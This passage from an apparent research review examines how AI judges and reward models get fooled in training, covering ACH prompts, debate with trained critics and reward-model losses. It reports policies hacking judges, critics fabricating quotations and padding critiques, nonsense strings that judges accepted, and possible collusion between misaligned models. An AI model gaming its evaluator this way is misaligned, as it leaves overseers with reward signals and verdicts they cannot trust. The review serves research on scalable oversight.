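No published experiment seems to have compared how many right and wrong answers AI judges reject with and without the full ACH procedure, so we don't yet know whether ACH prompts make them harder to fool. Existing studies test parts of the procedure, or models that use it for other tasks.

A medical AI agent in *MedEinst* (2026) comes close to using an ACH table. It gives every candidate diagnosis d a score:

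$$S(d) = w_m N_{\text{match}} - w_c N_{\text{conf}} - w_s N_{\text{shadow}}$$

The first count is the number of items of evidence that match the diagnosis, the second is the number that conflict with it, and the third is a further penalty. The weights w set how much each count matters. Unlike Heuer's rule, this score gives credit for supporting evidence. The agent bases its diagnosis on the score, its first impression, and similar earlier cases.

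An ACH prompt could also avoid Heuer's scoring rule by asking the judge for probabilities. In the shop example, the judge might estimate that servers without the update would slow down with a probability of 0.05 if the update were the cause and 0.9 if visitors were. That gives a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of the visitors. A slowdown at 9:05 might have a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, for a ratio of 1, so the judge would see that the policy's main argument doesn't help to choose between them. Nobody has shown that judges can estimate such probabilities well, but a developer can at least check the estimates against cases with known answers.

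*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of structured analytic techniques. The researchers removed the conclusions from 988 cases drawn from research papers, accident reports, company filings and similar documents, and asked fifteen models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. The models answered directly in one condition, and in the other could choose from 12 written procedures that intelligence analysts use, including ACH. Another AI model compared the results in pairs, and the researchers turned its preferences into ratings like those used in chess.

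The procedures raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average change was about zero. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of 58, while the best and worst entries were about 340 points apart. Stronger models did not benefit more or less than weaker ones.

Separating the ratings by type of case gives a clearer picture:

| Type of case | Hypotheses requested | Models that improved | Average change |
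| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, IT failures, safety investigations | Several | 11 of 15 | +25 points |
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | One | 3 of 15 | −25 points |

The procedures may therefore help models to produce a range of hypotheses but make them worse at settling on one. A judge needs both abilities, since it has to think of several explanations and then give one verdict. The researchers also read the models' working notes and found that some models wrote rich analyses with several plausible explanations and then submitted only a narrow selection. But the two groups of cases also differ in subject, and the researchers didn't measure the effect of ACH separately from the other 11 procedures.

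### Whether models can think of good alternatives

An ACH table is only as good as the hypotheses in its columns. *Before the Action* reports encouraging results on models' ability to write them. When models answered directly, the AI judge rated the hypotheses of the best three above those taken from the experts' documents, and those of the other 12 below. Human experts also judged 1,500 of the comparisons, and their overall ranking of the models was very similar.

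These ratings measure whether the hypotheses are well grounded, distinct and useful to investigate, but not whether the list contains the true explanation, which matters most to a judge. For example, the tanker table looked reasonable even though it had no column for a police inspection.

*Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a different test, which changed the facts of a situation and asked models for a new hypothesis that fitted them. Even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025, showed notable limitations, though newer models may do better. The task is close to a judge's task of finding other explanations for the evidence.

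Neither test included a persuasive explanation. A judge that has just read a good argument for the update may find it harder to think of other causes, so developers should measure how good its alternatives are after it has read one. They could take questions where the true answer is known and the policy's answer is wrong, and count how often the judge lists the true answer. If it does so in 40% of cases, weighing the listed alternatives better can lead it to the true answer in at most 40%. In the other cases, the judge could still reject the wrong answer, but without knowing the right one.

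### How an ACH prompt can fail

**Weak alternatives.** The judge may list rivals that are easy to dismiss. Suppose it compares the update with a power cut and a cyberattack. The log contradicts both more strongly than it contradicts the update, so the policy's wrong answer ranks first, and the judge has a table that seems to confirm it. Rejecting two weak rivals may even make the judge more confident. Similarly, explaining how the hopeless Marlins could win did little to lower baseball fans' confidence in the Expos. One safeguard is to add a column for "some other cause" and instruct the judge to accept the policy's answer only if the evidence supports it directly.

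A judge may write down the right evidence and then ignore it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges often ruled for one side of a claim when the evidence pointed both ways, even though they could rule that it was mixed. In one condition, they listed the evidence for and against the claim before ruling. In most of the cases where they still made this mistake, they had listed the counter-evidence themselves. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 of these cases.

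AI agents make a similar mistake when they collect the evidence themselves. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes agents that ran experiments to find the cause of a fault. Only 24.1% of the experiments they chose could distinguish the true cause from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. Nearly every agent still found such evidence at some point and typically ran another 16 experiments afterwards, but the evidence didn't change its diagnosis. Similarly, some analysts in the tribe experiment reached conclusions that their own ACH tables didn't support.

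A developer can have the judge rate each log entry against each cause, then use an ordinary program to combine the ratings into a verdict. This prevents the judge from giving a verdict that contradicts its own ratings, but the judge can still adjust the ratings to fit an answer it has already reached. The *Iowa* participants did this when they gave more weight to evidence for their favourite explanation. Having the judge rate the evidence before it sees which cause the policy chose would help. That is possible with a log, but not when the policy's explanation is the only evidence.

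The judge may make the same mistake as the policy, especially if they are the same model or learned from similar data. In the main image experiment, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers. When it judged them without explanations, it rejected 17.7% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of all 14 judges. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 28% of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 41% of GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers but only 31% of its own.

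Both models also rejected fewer right answers when the answers were their own, so they seem to favour their own answers in general. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second set had only 50 wrong answers and the two models probably made their mistakes on different questions. But solving first should do little in this situation, and it raised GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate for its own wrong answers only from 13.4% to 14.8%.

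An invented calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers are right and that a judge, working alone, reaches the same answer in 80% of those cases. If it repeats the policy's wrong answers only 10% of the time, agreement between the two is strong evidence:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.92$$

If the judge repeats half of the errors made by the model it evaluates, the probability that an answer they agree on is right falls to about 0.71. A longer prompt doesn't solve this, because the judge fills in the ACH table with the same mistaken beliefs. Kim and Torr warn that the problem also affects groups of models, since similar models can reinforce each other's errors.

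A policy can learn to include alternatives in its own explanation for show. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes a hypothesis-writing strategy that researchers optimised against an AI judge. One of its instructions is to "explain why the opposite direction is also a priori plausible". On a private table of results, the judge's average score rose from 6.63 to 8.75, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 40% to 3%, no better than chance.

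That sentence was only one part of the strategy, and in related comparisons the judge gave the extra points mainly for novelty, so mentioning the opposite may have contributed little. But an explanation that discusses alternatives looks careful even if the policy tested none of them. If a judge is told to reward answers for considering rival explanations, training will probably produce more discussion of rivals whether or not the answers improve. The judge should therefore come up with the rivals itself and give the policy no credit for listing them.

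## Giving the judge a rival argument from a second model

A judge that lists its own alternatives may produce only weak ones, and nothing rewards it for finding better ones. In debate, a second model, the critic, looks for them instead, and it scores higher when it persuades the judge that the answer is wrong. In the online shop example, the policy attributes the slowdown to the software update, the critic replies that two servers without the update also slowed down, and the judge reads both arguments before deciding.

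Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts the early experiments, which had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the story being debated, perhaps partly because the debaters quoted it. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, found weaker benefits or none when the judge could see all the material.

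Most of these tests used models that were not trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is an exception. Training two opposing debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a lone advocate to win made no difference. The judge was almost as accurate when it read arguments from two opposing advocates who never saw each other's arguments. Seeing a case for each side therefore seems to have helped more than the rebuttals did.

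### How the two players earn their rewards

The most informative training experiment is the one from August 2026 by Kenton and colleagues, in which a policy without a critic learned to write comments in the judge's voice. With a critic, each round works as follows:

1. The generator receives a problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads everything and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
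4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic gains only what the generator loses, so training pushes it towards whichever objection turns the most votes against the generator. One model plays both roles under different prompts and learns from both. It can reason privately before it writes, but the judge and the other player see only the final text. The judge's weights are frozen.

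After training, the developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is innocent. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the generator's answers improve.

Even an unfair critic can be useful, because algorithms like GRPO compare several answers to the same question. Suppose a judge without a critic gives 0.9 to both a right solution and a persuasive wrong one. Training can't tell them apart. If a critic lowers the right solution to 0.6 and the wrong one to 0.2, both look worse, but training now favours the right one. If the critic wins every time, both solutions score 0 and the generator again learns nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

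### Competition mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model started out slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The researchers held out half of the problems and measured accuracy on those.

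Without a critic, accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's evaluations also became less thorough, even though its weights stayed the same. Its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the policy's steps and accept claims without justification.

The researchers tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

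$$\text{MCC} = (w - v)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

Here w and v are the judge's rejection rates for wrong and right answers, p is the share of answers that are right, and a is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the earlier invented example of the policy that learned to explain its wrong answers fluently, the judge's MCC would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.10. A judge that rejects almost everything also scores close to 0, so a judge can't score well by being extremely suspicious. But the MCC can change when only the decision criterion moves, so it isn't a pure measure of discriminability.

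With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. The 2-point gain is small and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is higher with a critic, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

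Stable accuracy matters more than peak accuracy because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't stop training at the best moment. But debate was slower, because only half of each batch trained the generator and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

### Keeping the critic in check

The critic also learned to fool the judge. One prompt told it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, it behaved the same way under both prompts, because its reward was highest when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some of its objections pointed to steps that the generator had really skipped. Others were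 quibbles about wording, such as whether a number had to be real, which won a few votes but seldom a majority.

The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the rewards overrode the instruction during training, and its accuracy returned to roughly its usual peak.

Writing longer critiques was the critic's most effective trick. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques kept growing until it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, and training was stable at all three limits. They think debate training without some such limit will by default produce a critic that hacks the judge. But a critic with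 only 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar set-up. Their generator got better at mathematics, but their critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the easier problems before training, and they think this is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens.

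The generator could still improve under such a judge if right answers lost fewer votes than wrong ones. But the judge's verdicts would be useless for other purposes, such as deciding whether to show a particular answer to a user.

### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy with a critic alone. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge further.

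The debate transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations of their own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because the rebuttal gave it a reason to doubt the critic's false claims.

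The judge may limit how useful a critic can become. In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic with the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for being correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

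### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues examined this more closely with models they did not train. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct, with or without a critique from a second copy of the stronger model. The critic could agree with the solution if it found no fault.

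They measured the judge with macro-F1, the average of one score for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each score is high only if the judge finds most answers of that kind and rarely mislabels other answers as that kind. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Stronger model, judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Verdicts the judge checked, without and with a critic |
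| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic lowered the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. This improved discriminability, which the warnings and calls for caution in the image experiment did not. The improvement required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the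 critique instead of testing it.

This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability might account for the difference. But a developer can measure both conditions before using a critic. Rebuttals made no difference here either, and a single critique produced the whole gain. On programming problems, a second advocate for the solution was not an adequate substitute for the critic, so the benefit didn't come only from using more computation.

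A case published by Gould and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment illustrates why the judge has to check critiques. A policy had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. Two critiques tested the formula on the same small network, a central point with two neighbours, where it gives 6. The first critique's calculation also gave 6, but its conclusion was that the match was accidental and the formula wrong. The judge still put the probability that the solution was correct at 59%. The second critique's calculation gave 4, which it presented as a refutation, and the judge's probability fell to 0.

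Gould and colleagues describe the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The first move always reaches a new neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour from there takes three more moves on average. The formula and both critiques are wrong. The second critique convinced the judge only because its error happened to produce a value different from the formula's. The same mistake in a critique of a correct formula might have convinced the judge just as easily.

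### Whether the critic has to be trained

Training a critic is expensive, so it matters whether an ordinary prompted critic would do. Arcadia Alignment tested this with a cheap substitute for training called best-of-n, in which a program draws n answers at random from a pool and keeps the one the judge likes most. If the pool has N answers and the judge ranks them from 1 (worst) to N (best), the probability of keeping the answer with rank k is:

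$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 answers and n = 10, the answer the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of being selected instead of 2%. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but kept the one that most lowered the judge's rating of the answer. They used 28 problems in programming, visual logic and formal mathematical proof, with up to 50 answers per problem and 50 critiques of each answer.

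On the programming problems, choosing the answers that a judge without a critic scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of problem. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped little. Rebuttals improved results on programming and logic but worsened them on formal proofs, where giving the policy more time to think worked better than debate.

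Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn during training worked about as well as having no critic, or worse, and they consider it essential to train the critic together with the generator. The results may differ because the policies put different amounts of pressure on the evaluator. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that an untrained model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and carry it over to new problems. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that work across many questions.

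Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied how a policy finds tricks that fool a judge under sustained training. Their judges compared answers with a reference solution but sometimes accepted nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A trick can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so the researchers multiplied the two rates. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and succeeds 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and succeeds 90% of the time earns about one. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

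The product identified the first trick exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's error rate alone identified it in 6 of them, and the policy's habits alone in 2. The small policy almost never produced these tricks naturally, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data. The rates in an ordinary training run could be much lower, but a run with millions of answers gives rare tricks more chances to appear.

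Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. With the GRPO weights described earlier, a trick gets a weight of about +2.6 if it is the only accepted answer out of eight, but only about +0.6 if it is one of six accepted answers. A critic is therefore most useful on problems the policy can rarely solve, but it is also most likely to miss the error there.

Lyu and colleagues also blocked one trick by rule in each of four further runs, and the policy exploited a different one each time. They didn't test critics, but a critic that never changes could have the same weakness as a fixed rule. It lowers the success rate of the tricks it detects, and the policy can then find one it misses. A critic that trains alongside the policy might adapt to the new trick.

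### People as judges

Debate has helped people more consistently than it has helped AI judges, at least compared with one-sided advice. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer that was correct about half the time.

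In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. Their experiments had 507 human participants in total. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which explains the low starting accuracy.

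| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

One-sided advice corrected many mistakes but caused others. When the adviser in the COVID-19 experiment rightly disagreed with a person's first answer, the person ended up with the right answer 75% of the time. When it wrongly disagreed, people gave up a right answer 51% of the time. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to advisers, because the researchers made them defend false claims half the time. An adviser that could choose its own side would probably have been right more often.

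In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were still only slightly better than a coin toss after the debate. AI judges started out much more accurate but did not reliably improve. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that decline could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, however, every AI judge was more accurate after a debate than after one-sided advice.

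Presentation tricks can also sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices: an early statement meant to anchor the reader's judgement, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. The devices shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

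The 8.6 points probably overstate the average effect of such devices. The researchers first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, otherwise generating a new version. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by keeping those that move the judge, so the filtered debates may be close to what a trained debater would produce.

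People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so this difference may partly reflect which mysteries were harder. People who mentioned physical evidence in explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits the earlier point that judges need evidence that is hard to fake, but it doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

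### What a critic does that an ACH table does not

A critic attacks a single answer and doesn't need to offer a better explanation. In the shop example, it can win by pointing out the two servers without the update, even if it never mentions the rush of visitors. This is easier than the judge's task with an ACH table, which requires the judge to think of the visitors as a possible cause. The critic's result is enough for a training loop, which needs only a score for the policy's answer. But a good argument against piracy isn't enough for an analyst who wants to know what happened to the *Aegean II*.

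A table is useful because it tests the same evidence against every explanation. A critic can pick out something that looks odd under the policy's answer without considering whether it would look just as odd under any other. The judge then has to make that comparison, and the fact that the critic objected becomes weaker evidence as training continues. Suppose a critic at first objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the answer being wrong. If training teaches the critic to object to 99% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, the ratio falls to 1.04. An objection then helps only if the judge checks its content.

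Even a valid objection may not establish that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a real gap in its reasoning can still end in the right number. Once the critic has exposed the gap, the judge may have to work out the answer itself. A well-supported rival answer would then help more than another objection.

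The critic may also fail to object when it should. In this experiment the same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, so the critic could make the same mistake it was supposed to find. Kenton and colleagues add that, even in theory, debate works only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already seriously misaligned could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem, with no argument about either, and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that saw only one solution, because the judge's preferences between solutions depended on more than correctness. The researchers had expected a correct solution to make a wrong one easier to recognise.

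## Training reward models to compare explanations

The judges in the debate experiments had frozen weights, so a trick that fooled them once could keep working. Developers can also train the evaluator itself. Ideally, a trained reward model would compare each answer with a real alternative, accept fewer persuasive wrong answers as a result, and keep that improvement when developers train a policy against it. Most published methods have evidence on only one or two of these three points.

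### What the usual loss teaches

The usual loss for reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. If Δ is 2, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly and Δ is −2, the loss is 2.13. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

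This loss does not depend on how a wrong answer could come to look right. For example, suppose a reward model gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being fluent. In every training pair, the preferred answer is correct and fluent and the rejected one is wrong and clumsy, so the difference in reward, Δ, is always *a* + *b*. A model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 therefore has the same loss as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3. But if a policy produces a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy right one, the first model prefers the right answer with 95% probability and the second with 5%.

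The training data needs pairs in which both answers are fluent and only one is right, because Δ then equals *a*. More pairs of the existing kind wouldn't help. The methods below differ mainly in whether they supply the new kind of pair or make the model do work that fluency can't replace.

Researchers usually test reward models on benchmark pairs and count how often the model scores the better answer higher. Unlike a count of rejected wrong answers, this measure doesn't improve when a model becomes more inclined to reject answers, because the model has to pick one of the two. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a d′ of 1 corresponds to choosing correctly 76% of the time. But the wrong answers in a benchmark mostly come from models that never trained against the evaluator. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of reward models that benchmark accuracy may not predict how useful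 a reward model is for selecting answers or training a policy.

### Scores without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to reward models for mathematics to test what the models rely on. They removed the question, the first or second half of the solution's steps, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with the wrong questions and replaced the numbers in questions with random ones.

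Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Leaving only the final answer changed them much more, and so did altering the numbers, especially in school mathematics problems. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of eight solutions by a small Llama model. These are the average accuracies over four benchmarks:

| What the reward model saw | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
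| --- | --- |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0% |
| *No selection* | 24.8% |

About 70% of the benefit of selection remained when the reward model scored solutions without the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mostly check whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the problem.

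The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. A mathematical solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so a careful human could also find many errors without seeing the question. And a solution deserves a lower score when the numbers in the question change, because it no longer answers the question. The models do use the question when they have it. The worrying case is a solution that misreads the problem slightly and then reasons perfectly, because it has the coherence that these models reward. The models were also trained on labels of "right" and "wrong" instead of preference pairs, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with correctness labels doesn't solve the problem.

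### Writing an analysis first

Reasoning reward models write an analysis before they decide, and training rewards them for deciding correctly.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a simple version. The model reads a question and two answers, reasons, and names the better answer, for which it gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It learned from about 420,000 pairs. For 180,000 of these, the researchers checked the answers against a key. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they trained "direct" judges on the same data that gave only the verdict. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, a public set of about 3,000 pairs:

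| Type of question | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |

Reasoning helped a lot on problems that a model can work through step by step. Results on other problems were mixed, and the larger model lost 4 points on difficult chat questions.

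The second answer gives the model something to compare with, but both answers may contain the same mistake, and the model isn't allowed to reject both. The researchers also counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the model's analyses. Signs of switching perspective appeared in 41% of the analyses, compared with 34% for a similar model without this training. This is weak evidence that the model considered a rival explanation, because a model can write "alternatively" and then repeat itself.

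This is one of the few methods here that researchers have tested by training a policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions without answer keys. The model wrote eight answers to each question, the reward model compared each answer with four others, and the researchers converted the verdicts into chess-style ratings. The policy's accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose steadily during training. The researchers don't describe training a second policy on the direct judge's verdicts, so it's unclear how much the reasoning contributed. In other experiments, a judge that compared two mathematics solutions was hacked faster than one that saw a single solution, and policies learned to fool judges that reason at length.

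In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reward model first decides whether a question needs reasoning or is ordinary chat. For reasoning questions, it solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria. Training starts with about 8,700 analyses written by stronger models and continues with the same +1 and −1 rewards on at most about 100,000 preference pairs.

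Solving the problem itself can give the model a real alternative, although it has already seen the two answers in the prompt. With the same training data, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for a model that learned to give only the verdict. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style, they scored 79.1% and 75.4%. RM-Bench is closer to a test of persuasion than most benchmarks, but its wrong answers didn't come from a policy that had trained against the model.

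The reward depends only on the verdict, so the model can earn it with a bad reason. In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, the model compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It correctly chose the second list, partly because the first included "vision loss", which it considered atypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. Training would reinforce this analysis as strongly as a medically correct one.

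*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only 22,000 synthetic pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer is a solution with the wrong result. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that instead. These rejected answers may therefore be good answers to slightly different questions, the kind of mistake that a consistency check misses.

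The model judges every pair of answers in both orders and gets a reward only if it chooses correctly both times, so it can't earn rewards by always favoring one position. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that also requires the correct verdict in both orders, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0%, compared with 48.6% for the untrained model and 56.6% for an earlier method using the same data. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that the models learned to write their own reference answers and compare the given answers with them. So training can lead a model to produce alternatives, but the main results are again benchmark scores.

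### Guessing the question from the answer

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) presents FLIP, a method that gives a language model only the answer and has it infer the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one. Any general-purpose language model can make the inference, so no reward model has to be trained.

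For example, if someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is "pandas", the model may guess that the question was about China. This method considers real alternatives, in the form of other questions, so it can catch off-topic answers. But it would still give a high reward to a persuasive wrong answer to the right question, such as the Belphin argument, because the model would guess the question correctly.

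On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four answers and chance is 25%, thirteen small models using FLIP averaged 59.6% on staying on topic, compared with 27.3% for the best ordinary prompting method. But FLIP scored barely above chance on factual accuracy (27.9%) and mathematics (27.2%). Its headline improvement of 79.6% over ordinary judges is large mostly because many of the small models scored below chance as ordinary judges.

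Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Suppose the question is "What animal symbolizes the United States?" and a wrong answer leads to the guess "What animal symbolizes China?" Three of the guess's four words match three of the question's six, which gives a score of 0.60. A correct answer might lead to "What is the national bird of the United States?", which scores 0.53. FLIP works better on longer answers, which contain more clues.

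Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with these rewards. With a 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator, its average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3% to 64.6%, compared with 63.5% when the same evaluator judged answers directly. The gain is small, but it persisted through training. The obvious way to exploit FLIP is to restate the question in the answer. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into bad answers, FLIP's accuracy fell but stayed above that of ordinary judges under comparable attacks. However, they did not test FLIP against a policy trained to improve the paraphrase.

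### Changing one quality at a time

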